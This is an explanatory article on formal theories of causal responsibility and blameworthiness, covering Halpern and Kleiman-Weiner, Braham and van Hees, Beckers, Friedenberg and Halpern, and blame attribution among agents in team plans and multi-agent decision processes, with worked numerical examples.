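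In a 2013 experiment, Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge contestants in a team game show. Each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. The teams varied in size and in how many members had to succeed. Participants first saw only the rules and used a slider to rate how critical player A was to the team's outcome. They then saw the results and rated how responsible A was. There were nine sets of four results. Some sets varied how close A was to being decisive while keeping A's importance under the rules constant, and others did the reverse.

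When A's importance was constant, the ratings followed the formula's order. The average rating was 48 when A was two changes away from being decisive, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was already decisive. A plain but-for test would have predicted no responsibility in the first two cases. The formula's values are 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, so people held a player who was not decisive more responsible than the formula implies.

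The formula did much worse when the rules for winning differed. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough to win, each member was decisive and has a degree of 1. If all four had to succeed, three other results would have to change before A's mattered, so A's degree is 1/4. Participants instead held A more responsible when everyone had to succeed. Ratings also differed between cases that needed the same number of changes (k). When two changes were needed, the average rating was 31 if the rules made A less important and 54 if they made A more important. When one change was needed, the averages were 25 and 66.

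Lagnado and colleagues explain this with a second factor, criticality, which is how important a player seems before anyone has acted. In their simplest version, a player has a criticality of 1 if the team cannot win without that player's success. If one success out of m players is enough, each of them has a criticality of 1/m. This rule had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' ratings of importance, compared with 0.62 for an alternative, the probability that the player's result would be decisive. The final model is a weighted sum of criticality and 1/(k + 1).

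| Model | Correlation with responsibility ratings | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being decisive | 0.59 | 24.4 |
| Criticality rule | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| But-for test | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| 1/(k + 1) | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality rule and but-for test | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality rule and 1/(k + 1) | 0.90 | 10.8 |

The table supports adding criticality much more strongly than it supports the exact formula 1/(k + 1). Replacing the formula with a but-for test lowers the combined model's correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89. The formula and the test make almost the same predictions in this experiment's situations, so the overall correlations cannot separate them well. Better evidence for a graded measure comes from cases in which people considered A fairly responsible for a result that A could not have changed alone.

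Criticality also helps explain the bystander effect, in which people feel less responsible for helping a victim when others are present. If one helper would have been enough and nobody helped, every bystander has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there were. But each bystander's criticality falls as the number of bystanders grows.

Some of the ratings do not fit even the combined model. Participants gave different ratings to players who were equally critical and already decisive, whereas 1/(k + 1) gives every decisive player a 1. In one pair of cases, A's average rating for a loss was 84 when one change would have made A's result irrelevant, and 95 when it would have taken three. Lagnado and colleagues propose counting the changes that would stop a player from being decisive as well as those that would make a player decisive. Their participants only judged teammates with the same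 goals and knowledge, so the experiment does not test the degree of blame, which depends on differences in what agents believe.

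## How do knowledge, alternatives and cost change an agent's blameworthiness?

Unlike the degree of blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on what else the agent could have done and how burdensome that would have been.

### Differences in probability

The calculation starts from the agent's epistemic state before the act, which here includes a utility function as well as the possible situations and their probabilities. The utility function assigns a number to each complete description of how things could turn out, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers.

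For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, the first step is to calculate

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ)).

Here Pr([A ← a]φ) is the total probability of the situations in which doing a would lead to φ. So δ is the amount by which the act made the outcome more likely than the alternative would have. If the alternative would have made the outcome at least as likely, δ is 0.

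Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. For an agent who does not pull the lever, δ is 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling the lever costs nothing, these are also the agent's degrees of blameworthiness. Pulling the lever was clearly the better choice, but the agent is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because pulling it would not have prevented them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this matches the law, where a prosecutor considers which particular outcomes a defendant is blameworthy for before choosing charges.

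The formula for blameworthiness accepts any probabilities, including ones the agent does not hold. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to have an accident, and using that belief would lower his blameworthiness for running over a pedestrian. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities he should have had, as they would for a doctor who neglected to read about a drug's side effects. They acknowledge, however, that people will not fully agree on what a reasonable person would have believed.

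### The cost of alternatives

Suppose Bob can save Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob does nothing, and Tom dies. Tom would certainly have lived if Bob had sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to give up their own life.

To allow for this, the modeler chooses some "action-cost variables" that describe burdens such as effort, time, danger and distress. The cost c(a) is the utility that the agent would expect to lose if these variables took the values that a gives them and a had no other effects. The degree of blameworthiness relative to one alternative is then

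db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) · [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N,

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. If the alternative costs no more than the act, the fraction is 1 and the degree is just δ. The fraction shrinks as the alternative becomes more expensive. The final degree of blameworthiness, db_N(a, φ), is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose that dying would cost Bob 100 and doing nothing costs him 0. If N is 200, his degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is 1 · (200 − 100)/200 = 0.5. Now suppose that Bob could also have thrown Tom a rope, which would have cost him 10 and saved Tom with a probability of 0.6. This alternative gives 0.6 · (200 − 10)/200 = 0.57. Since 0.57 is higher than 0.5, it becomes Bob's degree. Other values of N give different results:

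| N | Compared with dying | Compared with throwing the rope | Bob's degree without a rope | Bob's degree with a rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without the rope, Bob can be hardly blameworthy or almost fully blameworthy depending on the choice of N, because a larger N gives cost less weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to depend on the situation. They do not offer a way to estimate N, so the modeler has to decide how much a burden excuses an agent, which is much of what people disagree about in cases like Bob's.

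Requiring N to be larger than every cost also has some odd effects. The fraction can never reach 0, so Bob is always at least slightly blameworthy for not sacrificing himself. An irrelevant option can also raise his degree of blameworthiness. Suppose Bob could have burned down everything he owns, which would have a cost of 1,000 and wouldn't help Tom. If the modeler lists this option, N has to be more than 1,000, and Bob's degree for not sacrificing himself rises above 0.9.

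Taking the highest value over all alternatives works badly for good outcomes. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob's degree of "blameworthiness" for Tom's survival is 1, because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define praiseworthiness separately. They compare the act with a default, such as doing nothing, give more praise for costlier acts, and give none for outcomes that the agent did not intend. Their formula is meant to stay between 0 and 1 but can exceed 1. For example, the degree of praiseworthiness is 1.25 if an act costs 100 more than the default, raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 and is the lowest-cost way to do so, and the constant corresponding to N is 200.

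### Intention

The degree of blameworthiness does not depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, using the agent's utilities. An agent intended an act if it had at least two options and no other option had a higher expected utility.

Roughly, an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been settled in advance. The test holds some outcome variables at the values the act would give them, and checks whether an alternative would then have been at least as good for the agent. The agent intended to affect the variables in the smallest set that passes this test. To have intended a particular result, the agent must also have considered it possible and liked it at least as much as the other possible results. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the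 patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails.

In the trolley problem, an agent can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. The probability of the man's death is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. Leaving the lever alone would cost the agent nothing, so an agent who pulls it has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the man's death. The five lives saved do not reduce this degree, just as they do not reduce the degree of responsibility.

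However, the agent intended only to save the five, and the man's death was a side effect. The agent would still have pulled the lever if the man were going to die anyway, but would have had no reason to pull it if the five were going to survive anyway.

In a variant called the loop, the side track leads back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically find it less acceptable to pull the lever in this version. The degree of blameworthiness for his death is still 1, so any difference must come from intention. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable for an agent who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision.

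### Blame without causation

The degree of blameworthiness depends only on probabilities from before the act, so an agent can be blameworthy for an outcome that its act did not cause or that never happened.

The effect appears in a case of preemption where two assassins shoot at a victim, and either shot would be certain to kill if the other assassin did not fire. Assassin 1's bullet arrives first and the victim collapses, so Assassin 2's bullet misses. Before firing, Assassin 1 thought there was a 0.9 probability that Assassin 2 would shoot, while Assassin 2 put the probability that Assassin 1 would shoot at 0.3. If holding fire would have cost them nothing, Assassin 1's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and Assassin 2's is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, even though only Assassin 1's bullet hit the victim.

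Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not necessarily hold Assassin 2 morally responsible for the death, because they treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility, and under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition Assassin 2's shot is not a cause. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they decide on punishment. The degree of blameworthiness is closer to a judgment of wrongness.

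Leaving causation out also makes the degree of blameworthiness easy to compute. For each situation and each available act, a program only has to solve the model once and check whether the outcome occurs, whereas computing the degree of blame requires searching through contingencies.

### Opportunity to avoid causing the outcome

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) set three conditions for an agent to be morally responsible for an outcome: the agent chose autonomously, the choice was a causal factor in the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They analyze games in which each player chooses a strategy without knowing what the others will choose.

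One way to identify causes is the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. In one example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough. Each walker passes the test, because each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the trunk, and the other member of that pair could not have lifted it alone.

To decide whether an agent could have done otherwise, Braham and van Hees compare the "avoidance potential" of the available strategies. In their 2009 draft, a strategy's avoidance potential is the number of combinations of other players' choices in which it would not be a cause of the outcome, counting only choices that the others might rationally make. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they put the idea in terms of probability and argue that agents should choose a strategy that makes them less likely to be a cause. An agent who caused the outcome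 is responsible if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe avoidance potential as roughly the probability that the act does not result in the outcome. But Braham and van Hees distinguish avoiding the outcome from avoiding being a cause of it. Suppose two snipers both shoot and kill someone, and Sniper 1 knew that Sniper 2 would shoot whatever happened. Sniper 1 could not have saved the victim, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0. Braham and van Hees still hold him responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting.

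They also treat cost differently. A carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over his car, which the carjacker says he will use in a bank robbery. The driver hands it over, and people are injured in the robbery. Braham and van Hees do not hold the driver responsible, because it would be unreasonable to expect him to risk his life. They ignore unreasonable alternatives, which they call "ineligible". If dying for Tom is ineligible, Bob is not responsible for Tom's death at all, whereas his degree of blameworthiness is always above 0.

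This avoids having to choose N, but it still requires a judgment about which alternatives are reasonable, which Braham and van Hees leave to a separate moral theory. They also define only whether an agent is responsible, not to what degree, although they say that avoidance potential would be a natural basis for degrees of responsibility.

Braham and van Hees's account has trouble with backup plans. Suppose Assassin 1 can poison a victim in the morning, and Assassin 2 plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if Assassin 1 has not used the poison. Assassin 1 uses it, so Assassin 2 never fires. But Assassin 2's plan still passes the NESS test, because it guaranteed the victim's death. Braham and van Hees agree that this result is wrong and recommend applying the test to a game tree in such cases, but they do not work out how.

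### Beckers's causal condition

Beckers keeps the general approach of Braham and van Hees but uses causal models. He holds an agent responsible for an outcome if its act caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Both conditions need further definition, and he argues that neither Braham and van Hees nor Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define either one correctly.

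Beckers's first objection to Braham and van Hees concerns Assassin 2, whose bullet misses. Their games go directly from the players' strategies to the outcome, here by the equation V = max(A₁, A₂), where V is the victim's death and A₁ and A₂ are the two assassins' decisions to shoot. The equation cannot represent whose bullet arrived first, so Assassin 2 counts as a cause of the death. Beckers thinks Assassin 2 is blameworthy for shooting but not responsible for the death.

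Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, summarizes a reply from Braham and van Hees. They agreed that the causal condition should use actual causation, as Halpern and Pearl defined it in 2005, but said the NESS test was good enough for the examples they discussed. Beckers said the test failed even in simple cases, and he preferred to repair it rather than adopt Halpern and Pearl's definition.

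One repair is to add variables for the hits, H₁ and H₂, and apply the NESS test to each step in a chain. Assassin 1's shot then causes H₁ = 1, which causes the death. But suppose Assassin 1 does not shoot and Assassin 2 kills the victim. Assassin 1's bullet did not hit because he did not shoot, and Assassin 2's bullet hit and killed the victim because Assassin 1's did not. Each step passes the NESS test, so under this repair Assassin 1 caused the death by not shooting.

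Beckers therefore uses a "counterfactual NESS" test. An act is a cause only if it leads to the outcome along some chain and some alternative would not have led to it along the same chain or a shortened version of it. If Assassin 1 had shot, the victim would have died through the chain A₁, H₁, V. This is a shortened version of the actual chain A₁, H₁, H₂, V, so not shooting is no longer a cause. If Assassin 1 does shoot, his shot remains a cause, because not shooting would have led to the death only through the longer chain.

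Beckers also rejects the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. One of his examples is a variant of the case in which A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner. In the variant, C shoots only because B does not. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, so A's loading and B's failure to shoot are together a cause under the modified definition. A's loading is therefore part of a cause, even though B never fired the gun. Under the counterfactual NESS test, A's loading is not a cause.

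The other example, from Rosenberg and Glymour, is a gang whose members always obey their leader. He orders them to join him in shooting someone, they all shoot at once, and any one of the shots would have been enough. If the leader had not acted, the others would not have either, so his act is a but-for cause. The others' shots are not parts of a cause under the modified definition, since AC3 removes them from any joint cause that includes the leader's act. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. The counterfactual NESS test counts all the shots as causes. Neither example affects the degree of blameworthiness, which does not use a definition of cause.

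Beckers's own test is open to an objection he made against Halpern and Pearl in 2019. Jones wants a patient dead and injects him with a medicine, knowing that the patient is allergic to it. The patient dies from the allergic reaction. Jones did not know that the patient had a disease that would soon have killed him without the medicine. In a second version, Smith is hiding behind a curtain and will shoot the patient if Jones does not inject him. The model of the first version has variables only for the injection (I), the reaction (R) and the death (D). The model of the second adds a variable for Smith's shot (S).

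| Version | Equations | Cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition? | Cause under the NESS test? | Cause under the counterfactual NESS test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | R = I; D = max(R, 1 − I) | No | Yes | No |
| Smith | R = I; S = 1 − I; D = max(R, S) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Beckers objected that adding an intermediate event should not change whether Jones is responsible. But it changes the verdict of the counterfactual NESS test too. Not injecting would have led to death through the chain I, D in the first version and through I, S, D in the second, and only I, D is a shortened version of the actual chain I, R, D. The ordinary NESS test, which Beckers used in 2019, gives the same verdict in both versions, but under that test, the assassin who does not shoot is also to blame.

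### Beckers's epistemic condition

Beckers's epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed before acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the probabilities of the outcome, while Braham and van Hees compare the probabilities of causing it. Beckers uses an example involving a bomb to show that these comparisons can conflict.

The bomb has three detonators and two switches. Detonator 1 works when only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works when only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. Assassin 2 controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1. Assassin 2 turns on switch 2, Assassin 1 leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

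| Assassin 2's choice | If switch 1 is off (0.4) | If switch 1 is on (0.6) | Probability of an explosion | Probability that Assassin 2 causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 on | Detonator 2 works | Detonator 3 works | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch 2 off | No explosion | Detonators 1 and 3 work | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If switch 1 is on, leaving switch 2 off counts as a cause of the explosion because detonator 1 would not work if switch 2 were on. Assassin 2 therefore minimized the probability of causing the explosion by turning on switch 2, even though this made the explosion certain. Beckers concludes that the probability of the outcome should take priority over the probability of causing it.

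The example is weaker as an objection to Braham and van Hees's original theory. Their games leave out the detonators and represent only that the bomb explodes if either switch is on. Leaving switch 2 off is then never a cause of an explosion, and turning it on always is, so Assassin 2 would be responsible under their theory. The problem arises when one combines their avoidance condition with a detailed causal model, as Beckers does in his translation of their theory.

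Beckers uses the example of a firing squad of ten highly trained marksmen to argue against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison. If each marksman is certain that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots, δ is 0 for all of them. If responsibility required a positive δ, nobody would be responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already defended a degree of 0 in a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If the probability that Black would have succeeded is 1, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, although he intended to kill Smith and caused his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to voting for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They find 0 reasonable if the army was certain to succeed, but say that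 nobody could be certain of that, so the degree would be positive in practice. This reply does not help much with the firing squad, because a marksman who is sure that his own shot would kill, and thinks there is a 0.99 probability that the others will kill the prisoner anyway, is still blameworthy only to degree 0.01.

In the 2012 *Mind* version of their paper, Braham and van Hees say their theory can also allocate responsibility in Frankfurt's example. Beckers objects that their game makes Black a cause of the death too, although he only watched. According to Beckers, they admit that their test cannot handle conditional plans like Black's but say this does not matter when the question is about Jones. Beckers replies that a theory cannot be defended by looking only at its sensible results.

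Beckers's own definition combines the two comparisons. An agent whose act caused the outcome is responsible for it if, given the agent's beliefs before acting, some alternative

- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The first condition makes Assassin 2 responsible for the explosion. The second makes each marksman who caused the prisoner's death responsible for it, because he could have avoided being a cause without making the death more likely.

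To turn this into a degree, Beckers takes the alternatives that make the outcome least likely and picks the one among them that is least likely to cause it. Call it a″. The degree of responsibility of an agent who meets the definition is

d = [Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a″]φ)] + α · max(0, Pr(a causes φ) − Pr(a″ causes φ)),

where α is the weight of causing the outcome, and each probability of causing assumes that the agent performs the act in question. An agent who does not meet the definition has a degree of 0.

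For Assassin 2 and the bomb, the first difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second is 0.4 − 0.6, which is negative and counts as 0, so d is 0.4. For a marksman who was sure his shot would be a cause of the death, the first difference is 0 and the second is 1, so d is α.

Beckers does not say what α should be, and the choice can greatly change how two agents compare. Suppose a reliable assassin and a hesitant one shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been enough to kill. The reliable assassin thought there was a 0.1 probability that the other would shoot, and the hesitant one thought there was a 0.9 probability. Their degrees of responsibility are 0.9 + α and 0.1 + α, respectively. If α is 0.1, the reliable assassin is five times as responsible as the hesitant one (1.0 and 0.2). If α is 1, he is less than twice as responsible (1.9 and 1.1), and both degrees are above 1.

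This measure ignores the cost to the agent, which Beckers leaves to a later theory of praise and blame. Bob has the highest possible degree, 1 + α, because his failure to act caused Tom's death and he knew he could prevent it by giving up his own life.

As evidence for the measure, Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado on how people judge typical and unusual behavior. When either of two acts was enough for the outcome, participants held an agent who acted typically more responsible than one who acted unusually. When the outcome required both acts, they held the agent who acted unusually more responsible. Beckers's measure ranks the agents as the participants did in both cases. For example, if both assassins had to shoot for the victim to die, the hesitant one would have expected his shot to be decisive with a probability of 0.9, and the reliable one with a probability of only 0.1.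 The measure gives the same ranking for every positive α, so these experiments do not help to choose a value for α.

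## How is blame divided among agents who act together?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness takes everyone else's behavior as given, which is a problem when many people do harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and all the fish die.

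One fisherman's restraint would have saved the fish only if exactly nine others had overfished. Suppose he thought each of the other 99 had an independent 0.2 probability of overfishing. The probability of exactly nine doing so is then about 0.0017, so his degree of blameworthiness can't be higher than that. Even if all 100 fishermen had this degree, the total would be only about 0.17. Substituting the beliefs they should have had wouldn't raise the degrees, because they expected overfishing and were right.

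Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed the problem in a similar example, where they found it disconcerting that each of n fishermen could have a degree of blameworthiness well below 1/n. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree close to 1, because together they could have limited their fishing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility might help divide this figure among the fishermen, but left the question open. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one fisherman's choice became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/91. That is close to an equal share, but it doesn't account for how hard it would have been to get the others to stop.

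### The blameworthiness of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern keep the formula for individuals but compare two epistemic states instead of two acts. E₁ contains the probabilities as they stood, and E₂ contains probabilities that the group could have brought about by coordinating. For a group G and an outcome φ, the degree of blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

gb_N(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = max(0, Pr₁(φ) − Pr₂(φ)) · [N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)] / N.

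Here c(G, E) is the cost to G's members of bringing about E, including the expected cost of their actions. As before, a larger N gives cost less weight. The group's degree is the highest value for any E₂ it could have brought about at finite cost.

A fuller model would describe how the fishermen might have coordinated. They could have lobbied politicians for a limit on catches, or installed sensors to monitor one another. One of them might have taken the others on a boat trip to make them feel responsible for the lake, though the boat could also have polluted it. Friedenberg and Halpern think it may be impossible to describe all these options in a causal model. Instead, the modeler directly specifies which probabilities a group could have achieved, and at what cost. This makes the formula usable, but its results depend on how accurate these estimates are.

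The cost of coordination depends on whether it was feasible, not on whether anyone wanted it. If no two fishermen speak the same language, this cost is so high that the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. If some of them could have imposed an effective fine on overfishing at low cost, that smaller group is highly blameworthy. Any larger group that includes them is at least as blameworthy, because it could have done the same.

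It is less clear whose beliefs to use, since a group has no obvious epistemic state of its own. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or those that society considers reasonable.

### Each member's share

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide a group's degree of blameworthiness among its members. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to the group's degree, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join. Friedenberg and Halpern justify the Shapley value by efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (interchangeable agents get equal shares) and strong monotonicity (an agent that adds at least as much to every group in one scenario as in another is at least as blameworthy in the first).

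The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three, so any other division violates at least one of them. Other researchers have also used the Shapley value to divide responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a Shapley-based account for games with simultaneous moves alongside Friedenberg and Halpern's.

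Suppose that the fishermen could have coordinated at no cost, but that anyone outside the coordinating group was certain to overfish. Only groups of at least 91 could have saved the fish. All 100 fishermen together have a degree of blameworthiness of 1, and each fisherman's share is 1/100, although his individual degree is 0. Efficiency does not apply to smaller groups, so their members' shares need not add up to the group's degree. Ten fishermen, for example, have a group degree of 0 because they could not have saved the fish by themselves, but their shares add up to 1/10.

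### A committee vote

Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. All the members want it to pass, but some would rather not be seen voting for it. Agents 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails.

Agent 1 believed that each of the other six had a 0.6 probability of voting yes. She also believed that any group of n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would raise each of these probabilities by 5n percentage points. She could have switched her own vote at an additional cost of 2,000. Friedenberg and Halpern do not give the value of N, but 5,000 reproduces their results.

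Given agent 1's no vote, the bill passes only if at least four of the other six vote yes, which has a probability of 0.544. If all seven members had applied pressure, each of the six would have voted yes with a probability of 0.95, and the bill would have passed with a probability of 0.998. The difference is 0.453 and the cost is 700, so the group's degree for the bill's failure is 0.453 · (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390. If agent 1 had also switched her vote, the probability would have risen by only another 0.002, too little to offset the extra cost of 2,000.

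Her own share depends on what she adds to groups of every size. Because the other six members are interchangeable, it is the average of the seven differences in the fourth column below. The last column gives the differences for agent 2, who had the same beliefs except that switching her own vote would have cost only 500.

| Others already in the group | Degree without the agent | Degree with agent 1 | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds |
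|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.269 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.328 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.368 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.387 | 0.390 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| **Average** | | | **0.073** | **0.120** |

Agent 2 has the larger share of the blame because she would have given up less by voting yes. The whole committee's degree of blame is 0.390 in both cases because its best option was to apply pressure without either agent switching their vote.

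Agent 1's degree would be 0.196 if she were the only agent and the others were part of her environment. Dividing the group's blame therefore reduces hers, although it increases the fishermen's. Committee members can largely substitute for one another, so what they could each have done alone adds up to more than what they could have done together. The fishermen's blame increases because they could have changed the outcome only by acting together.

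Friedenberg and Halpern also vary the beliefs and the vote:

| Agent | Difference from agent 1 | Degree of the whole group | Agent's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3n percentage points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others vote yes with a probability of 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.125 |
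| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Agent 3 is more blameworthy than agent 1, even though the group is less blameworthy. If pressure has little effect, it matters more whether she changes her own vote.

The degrees in the last column do not add up to any group's total, because each comes from a different agent's beliefs. Efficiency guarantees a complete division only within one set of beliefs. Under agent 1's beliefs, for example, her own 0.073 and the other six members' 0.053 each add up to 0.390. A court that wanted to divide all the blame would have to choose one set of beliefs for everybody.

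### Failed team plans

Friedenberg and Halpern let each agent act only once. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) study plans that assign many tasks to different agents and specify the order of those tasks. They want to determine who is responsible when a plan fails, for example to decide who should get which tasks in the next attempt.

They turn the plan into a causal model. Each task t has three main variables, which record whether t is enabled, whether its agent intends to do it and whether the agent performs it. A task is enabled if earlier tasks have established its preconditions and no other task has undone them in the meantime. The agent performs the task if it is enabled and the agent intends to do it:

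performed(t) = min(enabled(t), intended(t)).

Alechina and colleagues use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of cause, but hold an agent responsible only for causes that are missing intentions. Let k be the number of events in a joint cause of the failure plus the number of variables held fixed, and let m be the number of those events that are intentions agent a lacked. Agent a's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all joint causes.

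Suppose agent 1 has to lay cables for traffic signals and agent 2 then has to surface the road over them. If agent 1 lays the cables but agent 2 doesn't surface the road, agent 2 has a degree of 1 and agent 1 has a degree of 0.

Now suppose that agent 2 also has to do some preparatory work before agent 1 can lay the cables, and that nobody does anything. Agent 1 had no chance to lay the cables, so an observer cannot tell whether he would have. If he was willing, the joint cause of the failure consists of two events, both agent 2's, and the degrees are 0 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If he was unwilling, the joint cause has three events and the degrees are 1/3 and 2/3. An observer who assigns a probability of 0.3 to agent 1 being unwilling should therefore assign degrees of blame of 0.1 and 0.9. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is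 explicit evidence against it, which would make agent 1's degree of blame 0.

This plan has only one way to establish each precondition, so a failure caused by missing intentions has a single joint cause. The agents' degrees then add up to 1, and each agent's degree is its share of the neglected tasks. With backups, the degrees can add up to more than 1. For example, if either of two agents could have laid the cables and neither was willing, each has a degree of 1, provided that everyone else did their part.

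Counting tasks makes the result depend on how the planner divides the work. If the plan lists surfacing the road as two tasks, agent 2's degree rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The definition also misses harm from tasks done at the wrong time. If agent 2 surfaces the road too early, agent 1 can no longer lay the cables and the plan fails. The model represents the bad timing with a variable that no agent controls, so both agents have a degree of 0.

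The structure of plans makes the degrees easier to compute than in causal models generally. If there is only one way to establish each precondition, a program can compute the degrees in polynomial time. If some preconditions can be established in more than one way, deciding whether an agent's degree is at least m/k is NP-complete. Planning algorithms usually add one task for each precondition, so many real plans are close to the easy case.

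### Blame for lost reward

A team may also achieve its goal but do worse than it could have. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure blame by the reward a team loses. They use a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which the transitions and the shared reward depend on the actions of all n agents.

Let J(π) be the expected total discounted reward when the agents follow the joint policy π. If π* is the best joint policy, the team's loss is Δ = J(π*) − J(π). For a group S, let Δ_S be the most that its members could have added to J(π) by changing their own policies while everyone else kept theirs. Blame is therefore measured in reward here and does not depend on the agents' beliefs.

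Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five ways of assigning it:

- Marginal contribution gives each agent i the blame Δ_i, which is what it could have added by itself.
- The Shapley value divides the loss as before, with Δ_S as the number for each group S.
- The Banzhaf index averages what i adds over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups of other agents, with equal weight for every group.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame in total as it can without giving the members of any group S more than Δ_S.
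- Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce, takes each group's Δ_S and divides it equally among the group's pivotal members. An agent is pivotal if it adds something to at least one group.

If p(S) is the number of pivotal agents in S, average participation gives a pivotal agent i the blame

β(i) = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) · Σ Δ_S / p(S),

where the sum runs over all groups S that contain i. Other agents get 0. The total blame is then the average of Δ_S over all the groups, which is usually less than the loss Δ.

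| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame is at most the loss | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Rationality: no group gets more than Δ_S | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry: equal contributors get equal blame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
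| Invariance: agents that never add anything get none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: adding at least as much to every group never means less blame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance monotonicity: a better policy never means more blame | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

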